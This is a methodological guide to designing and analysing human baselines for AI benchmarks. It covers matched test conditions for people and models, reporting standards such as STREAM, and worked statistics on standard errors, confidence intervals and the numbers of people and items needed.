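Even well-chosen participants can produce a misleading comparison if they and the model work under different conditions. In an image-recognition study, Ullman and his co-authors showed people ever smaller patches of photographs. People's accuracy was nearly perfect down to a certain patch size and then collapsed, while the accuracy of neural networks on the same patches fell gradually. The researchers concluded that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from the networks, but they had used experiments on people to choose the patches. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) chose the patches by testing a network instead, and the network's accuracy then collapsed in the same way.

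### What makes a comparison fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on this case and two others to recommend three ways of making comparisons fairer:

- *Limit machines like humans.* Tiny changes to a picture can make a network call a cat a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers required the changes to work on networks that saw the picture through a simulated retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
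- *Limit humans like machines.* Some networks label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- *Adapt the task to each.* Ullman's patches are the example here. Firestone compares this to research on reward, where nobody would offer dollars to rats.

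Firestone does not expect every study to do all three, and the last conflicts with the first two because it deliberately makes the tasks different. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a researcher can keep adapting the task until the gap disappears. Any adaptation therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the scores.

Cowley and colleagues also set out three principles. Researchers should design the test around the known differences between people and algorithms, give both matched trials, and follow good practice in psychology. They applied these principles to a task in which 134 people learned to recognise computer-generated objects. The objects were meaningless, so nobody could benefit from having seen them before. People saw five examples each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth. Blurred reminders of all six stayed on the screen during the test, because a network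 can store images perfectly and the study was not about memory.

On the hard trials, people recognised the familiar kinds 71.9% of the time and the new kind 70.4% of the time. The network scored 79.6% on the familiar kinds and 36.7% on the new one. People therefore did much better than the network with a single example, although Cowley and her co-authors admit that some may have just compared the test object with the blurred reminders. Aids like these reminders, which remove one disadvantage, can also make the task easier in other ways.

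For a text benchmark, the simplest approach is to give people and models the same materials during the test, and to make exceptions only where the same condition affects them differently.

### Instructions, examples and feedback

People and models should get the same label definitions, word for word. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) did this with 50 people who played a graphical game and models that played a text version of it. The instructions for responding have to differ, because people press buttons and models write their answers.

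Sometimes the same question is harder for models than for people, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this an auxiliary task demand. They cite experiments by Hu and Frank in which asking a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", often gave worse results than checking which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. The probabilities are a better measure of whether a model tracks grammar, but researchers should ask the model if they want to know whether it can label sentences on request, as people do in a baseline.

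Worked examples are easy to match between people and models, but past experience is impossible to match. The 20 practice items that each GLUE worker saw would fit into a prompt with their labels. Funke and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to a vision task, while a network may have only its training images. This difference affects how to interpret gaps that persist under matched conditions. Firestone cites nine networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and regards this as a deep difference from people. Funke and colleagues then took a network already trained on photographs, trained it on 28,000 further examples, and reached high accuracy on such problems. The network was able to learn the task, but people need only a few examples, so the two may still differ in how fast they learn.

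If a model has trained on thousands of labelled items from the benchmark, giving people the same number is impractical. The comparison is then between a trained model and untrained people, and the paper should say so.

Feedback belongs in the practice round, because during the scored items it can shift people's threshold, as in Wolfe's melanoma experiment. A model that gets each item in a separate prompt can't learn from feedback on earlier items. If the real job provides feedback, researchers can give it to people during the scored items too, and add the earlier items and their correct labels to the model's prompt.

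### Time, fatigue and item order

Whether a time limit is appropriate depends on what the study measures. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) showed people each sentence one word at a time, with half a second per word. It then gave them five seconds to answer a question about the sentence and counted late answers as wrong. These limits make sense in a study of why some sentences are hard to process, but they would be unfair in an ordinary baseline, because a model can refer back to the whole sentence while it answers.

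The closest equivalent to time for a model is the amount of reasoning it may write before answering. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, high reasoning effort let models match or beat people on the inference part of the task, though not on the sampling part. A study that used only the low setting could have reached a different conclusion about inference. Minutes can't be converted into words of reasoning, so exact matching is impossible. It is better to let people take as long as they need, run the model at the setting people would use in practice, and report both the time and the setting. Adding a second, higher setting takes little extra work and shows how much the result depends on the setting.

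Researchers can record time without limiting it. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants pressed a key when they finished reading, and only then saw the two possible answers. This gave separate times for reading and choosing, which can help distinguish a confusing text from a difficult choice.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from researchers at Google, argues that speed should be measured separately because a correct answer can come too late to be useful. A model that is slightly less accurate than people but takes two seconds instead of two minutes may be the better choice for some jobs.

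Models don't get tired, and tiring people out to match a long benchmark run makes little sense unless the claim is about long shifts. The sentence-processing study avoided fatigue by giving each person two practice items and one test item, which required ten people for each of 538 sentence–question pairs. With five participants, breaks are the only realistic way to limit fatigue.

Each person should get the items in a different random order, so that the same items don't always come last, when people are tired. Item order doesn't affect a model that sees each item in a fresh prompt, but such a model can't compare an item with earlier ones, as people can. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) kept each ChatGPT-4o chat open between tasks, so the model's earlier answers were still available to it. For a classification benchmark, the choice depends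 on the intended use, but separate prompts are usually right because most systems that label documents handle them separately. Researchers should also stop people from going back to change earlier answers. They should vary the order of the answer options for both people and models, because some models favour an option for its position.

### Reference material and tools

People and models should both be given, in full, anything that defines the task, such as a labelling guide. Other material is harder to decide on. A dictionary would spoil a vocabulary test, but it might be reasonable in a test of whether a contract clause is enforceable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures search ability instead if the AI system can search the internet. The paper recommends giving people at least the same tools as the system.

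A tool that helps one side may be useless to the other. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which the solver continues a pattern of letters in a shuffled alphabet. Models did worse on these than on puzzles with the normal alphabet, and some researchers took this as evidence that models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles require counting positions, which models of the time did unreliably without running Python code. People could look back at the printed alphabet. Giving Python to people who can't program would give both sides the same tool without helping those people. It is fairer to let people use pen and paper and let the model write out its reasoning or run code.

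People in a human baseline should work without AI tools. Testing whether people with AI do better than people or AI alone requires a separate group of participants.

### Attempts, blanks and malformed answers

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* notes that claims of human-level vision often rely on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Firestone suggests asking people for a ranked list as well. On a benchmark with two or three labels, extra guesses make the score almost meaningless, so people and models should each give one answer per item.

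People and models can't do some tasks under the same conditions. AwarenessBench measures how stable a model's self-image is by asking it questions, such as what its favourite flower is, ten times each, with a new session every time. People would remember their earlier answers, and Li and colleagues left this task out of the human test.

Missing answers can change a score by more than the gap under study. Suppose a model gives 40 correct labels on 50 items, six wrong ones and four replies with no usable label. It scores 80% if the four count as wrong and 87% if the researchers drop them. People rarely leave blanks, because most surveys require them to click an answer before continuing. On a two-choice test, guessing on four of the 50 items adds two correct answers on average, or four percentage points.

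The fairest rule for a model is to accept any reply that clearly names one label, even with extra words around it. The creativity study did something similar when it removed remarks such as "time is up!" from around the model's lists. If no label is clear, researchers can ask the model once more to choose, which matches the survey page that won't let people continue until they choose a label. Any answer still missing counts as wrong for both people and models. Strict format scoring is appropriate only if the claim is about a system that would fail on a badly formatted reply.

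A refusal on safety grounds should count as wrong when the test measures how the released model performs, but scoring refusals this way underestimates what the model is able to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose how much refusals affected the result, for example by giving the number of items refused.

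### Equal conditions or best conditions

If the question is what people and models can each do at their best, there is a good argument for giving each the conditions that suit them best, even if those conditions differ. McCaslin and colleagues take this view of tests for dangerous capabilities. An attacker would not limit a model to a plain prompt, so testers should try hard to get good results from it. People also need enough time, suitable resources and a reason to try. Otherwise, the human baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

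Equal conditions are better for a claim about a particular ability, such as judging grammar from the sentence alone, and best conditions for a claim about the most that either side could achieve. If the claim is that a model could take over a job, both the person and the model should work as they would in that job. The person may then have a reference library and ten minutes per document, and the model a search tool and a fixed budget.

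The comparison is unfair if only one side gets its best conditions. This happens easily, because researchers can try 50 prompts in an afternoon but rarely rewrite the instructions for people that often. They should choose the prompt using practice items, not test items.

For a small baseline, a sensible compromise is to use equal conditions for the main result and then rerun the model with its best prompt and tools. This costs far less than repeating the human test under better conditions. If people still score higher, the conclusion that they outperform the model is much stronger.

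### A session for five people and 50 items

This plan starts after researchers have chosen the 50 items, checked their labels and recruited five suitable people. It allows two minutes per item, about the same rate as AwarenessBench, which has a five-hour limit for 153 items.

1. **Pilot the session.** Ask two people from the same pool, who won't take part in the baseline, to label about 15 items from outside the subset. Time them, ask what confused them and fix the instructions. Then leave the instructions alone.
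2. **Explain the study.** Get any ethics approval first. Tell participants what the study is for, how long it will take, how much it pays and that they can stop at any time. Hold the session in person or by video call.
3. **Give the instructions.** Use the text that will go into the model's prompt, apart from how to respond. List the permitted aids and say that AI tools are not allowed.
4. **Practise.** Use ten more items from outside the subset, with the same balance of classes. Show the correct labels afterwards and answer questions about the procedure, but don't explain the labels beyond the written guide. The same ten items and labels go into the model's prompt.
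5. **Run the test.** Show the 50 items one at a time, in a different random order for each person. Collect a label first, then a confidence rating from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain) for a two-choice task, and then one sentence explaining the choice. Give no feedback and don't let people return to earlier items.
6. **Take breaks.** Offer five minutes after the 17th and 34th items. Record the time spent on each item, without the breaks.
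7. **Ask about the session.** Find out how people made their decisions, whether they recognised any items, what aids they used, how hard they tried and how demanding they found the work. Cowley and colleagues used a short workload questionnaire for the last of these, with mental demand rated from 1 to 7.
8. **Run the models.** Use the same 50 items, with a separate prompt for each, and apply the rule for missing answers that was fixed before the session.

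This takes about two and a half hours per person, including practice, breaks and questions. At $15 an hour, five people cost just under $190, not counting the pilot.

Researchers can learn from the answers about strategy what they would miss from the scores alone. Suppose three of the five people say they chose "unacceptable" whenever a sentence sounded old-fashioned. The instructions then failed to explain what the label meant, and the researchers should rewrite them and test new people, because the original five already know the items.

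### What to record

STREAM has three items on human baselines, each with a minimum and a fuller standard.

| Item | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many there were and their qualifications | How researchers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Scores | Suitable summary figures | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those figures, and any differences between the human and model tests |
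| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated people, the time they actually spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

McCaslin and colleagues want this information in the developer's own report even if somebody else collected the baseline. STREAM measures how well a report describes a test, not how good the test was, so a careless baseline could score well if it was fully described, though readers could at least see that it was careless.

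Under the standard, researchers should also report the model's exact version, the prompts, the tools, the sampling method and the limits on time or length. For a small classification baseline, they should add the full instructions given to people and models, the list of items, every individual answer and the rule for missing answers. The creativity study is a useful example because it prints the human instructions and the prompts side by side and publishes all the responses.

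*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question or full details of how the developers had prompted and equipped the model. All three reports included results from versions of the same virology test, but the Gemini report left out the human scores that the other two included.

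Reed and colleagues then added expert scores to the Gemini results and judged that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They noted that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, which only had to pick one answer. So at least that comparison favours the model. The choice of version also affects comparisons between models. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but o3 led by 44% to 35% on the harder one.

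These reports were among the most detailed of their time, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was improving. Academic papers have similar gaps. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged text written by models. The median paper gave seven of 20 details that a reader might need, and no paper gave all 20. Most stated the number of items (85%) and of people (77%), but only about half included the guidelines people had followed, and 29% mentioned pay. Mei, Hsu and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, so the proportion of papers with adequate detail is probably lower. Their survey did not cover human baselines for classification, but reports of those need much of the same information.

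Later researchers can also test new models without recruiting people again, but only if the original researchers kept the materials and people's answers. *CogGym* (2026) reused 258 experiments from 100 papers to compare 50 models with human answers on the same trials.

The description need not be long. For the session above, with invented details, it could read:

> Five professional editors from a trade association labelled the same 50 items as the model by video call. None knew the research team. They read the instructions in Appendix A and practised on ten other items with feedback. They had no time limit and took a median of 70 seconds per item. They could use a dictionary but not a search engine or AI tool. Each earned $40, whatever their score. One editor recognised two items. The model received the same instructions and practice items, had no tools and answered each item once in a separate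 prompt. It gave no usable label for one item, which counted as wrong. Appendix B lists all the items and answers.

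## How many people and how many items

Suppose five people each label the same 50 items, producing 250 answers. If those answers were independent, a score of 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/250), or 2.5 percentage points. (The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have over repeated samples.) But one person who misreads the instructions can get up to 50 answers wrong, and one misleading item can lead all five people to answer incorrectly. We therefore learn much less about people and items in general from these 250 answers than we would from 250 people each labeling a different item.

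### Error from people and error from items

Statisticians call a design crossed when everyone answers every item. With P people and I items, the standard error (SE) of the average individual's accuracy is given by

SE² = V(person)/P + V(item)/I + V(residual)/(P × I)

- *V(person)* is the variance of people's true accuracies, meaning the scores they would get on an endless supply of similar items.
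- *V(item)* is the variance of the items' easiness, meaning the share of the participant pool that would get each item right.
- *V(residual)* is everything else: lapses, lucky guesses, and items that suit one person and not another.

Suppose that average accuracy is 80%, that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the items' easiness has one of 25 points. The total variance of a right-or-wrong answer at 80% is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Subtracting 0.08² for people and 0.25² for items leaves a residual of 0.0911. For five people and 50 items, the three terms are:

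- people: 0.0064/5 = 0.00128
- items: 0.0625/50 = 0.00125
- residual: 0.0911/250 = 0.00036

The variances add up to 0.00289, so the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, more than twice the 2.5 points from the coin-toss formula. The 250 answers give about the same precision as 55 independent ones.

Using 500 items instead of 50 lowers the standard error to 3.8 points but requires ten times as many answers. Using 20 people and 50 items lowers it to 4.1 points. The standard error cannot fall below 3.6 points with five people, because more items do not reduce the first term, or below 3.5 points with 50 items, however many people take part. Medical researchers see the same pattern when several doctors (readers) judge the same set of patients (cases). In an example in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, doubling the cases halved the error variance but left the variance between readers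 unchanged.

A large number of answers can therefore be misleading. Lin gave 30 people 20 items for each of the three spatial tasks in StateSight, or 600 answers per task. If people and items varied as in the worked example, the standard error for one task would be 5.9 points, slightly larger than with five people and 50 items.

The formula also assumes that items are drawn independently. Items often share a source, such as questions about the same passage, and those that do tend to be easy or hard together. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with a language model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems built from templates. The model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The effect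 was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the typical standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

The classic correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. If the 50 items came from ten passages with five questions each, and ρ for their easiness was 0.2, the item term would be 1.8 times as large and the standard error would rise from 5.4 to 6.2 points. Drawing one question per passage is better if the benchmark has enough passages.

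### Calculating the standard error from the answers

Researchers don't know the true variances, but they can calculate the standard error from a spreadsheet with one row per person and one column per item:

SE² = s²(people)/P + s²(items)/I − s²(residual)/(P × I)

Here s²(people) is the variance of the row averages and s²(items) is the variance of the column averages. The residual for each answer is the answer minus its row average and its column average, plus the overall average, and s²(residual) is the sum of the squared residuals divided by (P − 1)(I − 1). The last term has a minus sign because both sets of averages contain residual noise, so the first two terms count it twice. Omitting the last term is a safe shortcut, which gives 5.7 points instead of 5.4 in the example.

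Planning a study requires an estimate of how much people's true accuracy varies, which is less than their scores vary. The Slovene volunteers' scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 6 points, but each volunteer answered only 50 items, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was probably closer to 3 points.

A mixed-effects model estimates the same kinds of variance and better handles missing answers and scores near 0% or 100%. Moskvina and colleagues used one to compare people and language models in 12 languages. Their mixed-effects model predicted the chance of a correct answer from the language and who was answering, with a random term for each item and each participant. They treated each run of a language model as a participant. This is convenient, but it assumes that runs vary as much as people do,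 and runs of one model probably vary less.

Another option is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them. Drawing from the 250 answers one at a time would wrongly treat them as independent. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a version that handles crossed data by drawing people and items separately. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if a sample contains one person twice and one item three times, that person's answer to that item counts six times.

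No resampling method gets the variance exactly right for crossed data, a result that the 2018 paper credits to McCullagh. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that the pigeonhole method counts the residual variance about three times, so its variance estimate is about three times too high when people and items have no effect. The method also understates the variance between people by a fifth when there are only five of them. In the worked example these errors nearly cancel, and the method gives about 5.6 points on average.

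### Why very few people need a wider interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. That multiplier is right if the standard error is known, but here researchers have to estimate it, and five scores give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. If true accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the variance estimated from five people is less than half its true value in about a quarter of studies. The interval is then too narrow, and researchers can't tell this from the data.

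A small sample gives an uncertain estimate of how much people vary, so a 95% confidence interval needs a larger multiplier, which comes from Student's t distribution. When all the uncertainty comes from differences between people, the multiplier is 2.78 for five people, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. A baseline from two people is therefore almost useless for estimating how people in general would score unless the two scores are nearly identical, and even that could be luck.

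In the worked example, some of the uncertainty comes from the 50 items, whose variance is easier to estimate. The standard approximation (Satterthwaite's) gives a multiplier of about 2.19 and an interval of 80% ± 11.8 points, or about 68% to 92%. The coin-toss formula would give 75% to 85%.

Data from outside the study can help when a study has few people. Qiu's experiments show the benefit for problems that share templates. With 100 problems from ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, and widening the intervals with a correlation estimated from separate pilot data raised it to between 93% and 98% across the designs with shared templates. In the same way, researchers with five participants could take the spread between people from a larger study on similar items, if its participants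 came from a similar pool. This is especially useful when the five scores are nearly equal, because a mixed-effects model may then estimate the spread between people as zero.

### Fixed people and fixed items

So far, both the people and the items have been treated as random, meaning as samples from a larger population. Researchers can also treat either as fixed, which removes the error from sampling it but limits the claim to the particular people or items used.

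| Treated as random | Standard error | 95% interval | What the 80% describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and items | 5.4 | ± 11.8 | People like these on items like these |
| Items only | 4.0 | ± 8.1 | These five people on items like these |
| People only | 4.1 | ± 11.3 | People like these on these 50 items |

If both the people and the items are treated as fixed, the score describes only how these five people did on these 50 items. The only remaining uncertainty is whether they would give the same answers again.

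Treating the items as fixed hardly narrows the interval here, because the interval then depends only on five people's scores, which raises the multiplier to 2.78. Doing so is justified when people answered the whole benchmark and the claim is about that benchmark alone. If they answered part of a small benchmark, the item term shrinks by the fraction they answered. With 50 items from a benchmark of 200, it falls by a quarter and the standard error drops to about 5.1 points.

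Treating the people as fixed makes sense for a company that wants to know whether a model could replace its own five reviewers, but not for a paper that reports "human performance".

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that items count as random if the researcher could have chosen others, even if they aren't a strictly random sample. Psychologists have warned since the 1960s against treating such items as fixed. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the problem with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would want the second title, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports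 only the first.

Westfall and his co-authors sampled 100 brain-imaging experiments and found that 63 used stimuli from which the researchers clearly meant to generalise. Yet they knew of no imaging study that had treated both people and stimuli as random. When they reanalysed several datasets that way, they found that the usual method had inflated the test statistics by 50–200% in most of them.

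An analysis that ignores variation between items understates the standard error more as the number of people grows. In the worked example, with 1,000 people and 50 items, it would report a standard error of 0.3 points, while the true figure for items of that kind would still be 3.5. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, correcting the analysis shrank the standardised effects by an average of 17% with 16 people and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli.

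### What medical reader studies recommend

Medical researchers have planned studies around the numbers of readers and cases for decades. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) used data from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist gives a random patient with a tear a higher rating than a random patient without one. They asked how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC between the two kinds of scan.

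Five radiologists needed 213 patients if both radiologists and patients were treated as random, 166 if the patients were treated as fixed and 126 if the radiologists were treated as fixed. With both random, six radiologists needed 170 patients and eight needed 134. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients were not enough.

These numbers don't apply to a human baseline, where differences in people's overall accuracy add error. The study had the same radiologists read two kinds of scan, so a radiologist who was good at both didn't add error to the comparison. Its precision depended instead on how much the difference between the scans varied from one radiologist to another. Hillis and Schartz's advice about small groups does apply to a baseline. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer than four, they would treat the readers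 as fixed and limit the claim to them.

Four people is a low minimum, and it makes more sense where people are alike. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites the recommendation in its plan for a study with 500 cases and 17 radiologists. The researchers expected residents to vary more than their seniors, so they recruited nine residents but only four senior residents and four consultants. Published studies rarely explain such choices. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) examined 29 experiments on clinicians working with and without AI support. Most had between two and 16 participants, and none explained how the researchers had chosen the number, although published advice suggests 10–15 experts.

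### Wilson, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals

Some scores come from a single list of right and wrong answers, given by one person, a model or a majority vote. If the items are independent and the person or panel is treated as fixed, the only choice to make is which interval for a proportion to use.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested interval methods on simulated scores from 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual normal formula for large samples. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 sets of answers for each, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items the rate was much lower. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%.

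Two methods worked well at every size. For x correct answers out of n, the Wilson interval is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √[x(n − x)/n + z²/4]

with z = 1.96 for 95%. It acts roughly as if the person had answered four more items and got two of them right, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the data, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

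The table shows what each method gives for high scores on 50 items, where they differ most.

| Method | 48 of 50 correct | 50 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 90.6–101.4% | 100–100% |
| Bootstrap | 90–100% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 86.5–98.9% | 92.9–100% |
| Bayesian | 86.5–98.8% | 93.0–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 86.3–99.5% | 92.9–100% |

The normal formula can produce an interval that extends above 100%, and after a perfect score both it and the bootstrap produce an interval of zero width. The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider its intervals wider than necessary. Wilson and Bayesian intervals are practically the same here, so the choice can depend on which is easier to explain.

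None of these intervals allows for differences between people. For 200 correct answers out of 250, the Wilson formula gives about 75–85%, which is again too narrow. A reasonable fix is to use the effective number of independent answers, 55 in the worked example, and the larger multiplier of 2.19. This gives 66–89%. Unlike the method that gave 80% ± 11.8 points, the Wilson formula can't produce a limit above 100%.

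Bowyer and co-authors also simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes. That model allowed for only one kind of grouping, so a human baseline would need a version with terms for both people and items.

Some samples are too small to make an interval worth reporting. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. A 50-item subset split evenly across five topics would have only 10 items per topic, which is below that limit.

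### Google's work on items and raters

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more items and more people per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises research on this question at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. It concludes that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, that more than ten may be necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters. These figures don't apply directly to a human baseline, because the research tested how reliably a benchmark can tell two models apart.

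In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to real ratings of items such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. For each item, the simulator produced answers from human raters, from a model A that answered exactly as people do, and from a model B that did the same but with some random noise. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and checked when a statistical test could show that A was better.

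The best split between items and raters depended on the measure. When they scored models by agreement with the majority vote, adding items helped more than adding raters. In four of five datasets, the smallest sufficient budget worked best with only one or two ratings per item; the exception had 12 possible labels. When they compared the full distribution of answers, many raters per item worked better. For toxic comments, 1,000 ratings were enough with 120 raters per item, or only about eight comments. The advice to use more than ten raters therefore applies mainly to benchmarks meant to capture the range of human opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures.

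The simulator also assumed that ratings of different items are independent, as if a new person rated each one, but in practice the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations, so the researchers could resample people and conversations separately. For majority-vote accuracy with 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when they kept track of who had given each rating. For the toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

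A human baseline with "one rating per item" could use one person for all the items or a different person for each. In the worked example, the standard error is still about 8 points if one person answers 2,500 items, because the full spread between people remains, but it is 0.8 points if 2,500 people answer one item each.

### Planning for a given budget

If everyone answers the same items, the standard error for a fixed number of answers is smallest when

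I/P = V(item)/V(person)

In the worked example, this ratio is 0.0625/0.0064, or about ten. The best split is therefore close to five people and 50 items for 250 answers, and ten people and 100 items for 1,000.

Rules of thumb from other fields can lead to a poor balance between people and items. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 stimuli. In the worked example, 40 people and 40 items would give a standard error of 4.2 points, while ten people and 100 items would give 3.7 points with 1,000 answers instead of 1,600.

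Giving people different items is often even better. Each new answer then adds a new item, and if no two people share an item, an ordinary analysis of people's scores is correct. But there is no majority vote, and a single answer per item is weak evidence of whether the answer key is wrong.

*RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of audio understanding, used a compromise with 24 participants and 640 items, in which any seven people in a group covered all the items between them. Each person answered about 91 items, and each item got two to five answers. Given the spreads in the worked example, this design has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with just over 3 if all 24 people had answered the same 91 items.

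The planning table uses the same spreads and treats both people and items as random. The intervals include the larger multipliers for small groups. Costs are based on the pay and timings of the five-person session: $15 an hour, two minutes per item and 50 minutes per person for everything else. Measurement researchers call this type of calculation a D-study. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, presents it as a way to choose how many items and raters to use.

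| Answers | People × items each | Cost | Same items for everyone: SE (95% interval) | Different items for each person: SE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 25 | $100 | 7.1 (± 16) | 5.6 (± 18) |
| 250 | 5 × 50 | $190 | 5.4 (± 12) | 4.4 (± 12) |
| 250 | 10 × 25 | $250 | 5.9 (± 12) | 3.5 (± 8) |
| 500 | 5 × 100 | $310 | 4.6 (± 11) | 4.0 (± 11) |
| 500 | 10 × 50 | $380 | 4.6 (± 9) | 3.1 (± 7) |
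| 1,000 | 5 × 200 | $560 | 4.1 (± 10) | 3.8 (± 11) |
| 1,000 | 10 × 100 | $630 | 3.7 (± 8) | 2.8 (± 6) |
| 1,000 | 20 × 50 | $750 | 4.1 (± 8) | 2.2 (± 5) |
| 2,500 | 5 × 500 | $1,310 | 3.8 (± 10) | 3.7 (± 10) |
| 2,500 | 20 × 125 | $1,500 | 2.9 (± 6) | 2.0 (± 4) |

With five people, collecting ten times as many answers narrows the interval only from ±12 to ±10 points. Ten people, each given a different 25 items, produce an interval narrower than ±10 points for $250. With four or five people, giving each person different items makes the score more accurate but doesn't narrow the interval, because the analysis has only four or five scores from which to estimate the error.

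The spread between people affects these figures most. With five people and 50 shared items, a spread of 3 points, as there may have been among the Slovene volunteers, would give a standard error of 4.3 points, and extra money would be better spent on items. A spread of 15 points, as there might be in a pool that mixes experts and novices, would give a standard error of 7.8 points, and extra money should go to recruiting more people. Two people are too few to measure this spread in a pilot, so researchers should take it from an earlier study or plan for several plausible values.

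## Testing whether the model and the people differ or match

A paper can claim that a model is better than people, that it is no worse, or that the two are equivalent. Each claim needs its own test, but all three tests can use a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy (model minus people) on the same items.

| Claim about the model | What the data have to show |
|---|---|
| Better | The whole 95% interval is above zero |
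| No worse | The lower end of the 90% interval is above minus the margin |
| Equivalent | The whole 90% interval is between minus the margin and plus the margin |

The margin is the largest gap the researchers are willing to ignore, and they have to fix it before they see any scores. The test for "no worse" is called a non-inferiority test, and it uses only the lower end of the interval. A 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end, so the test's error rate is the usual 5%. An equivalence test is two such tests, one in each direction.

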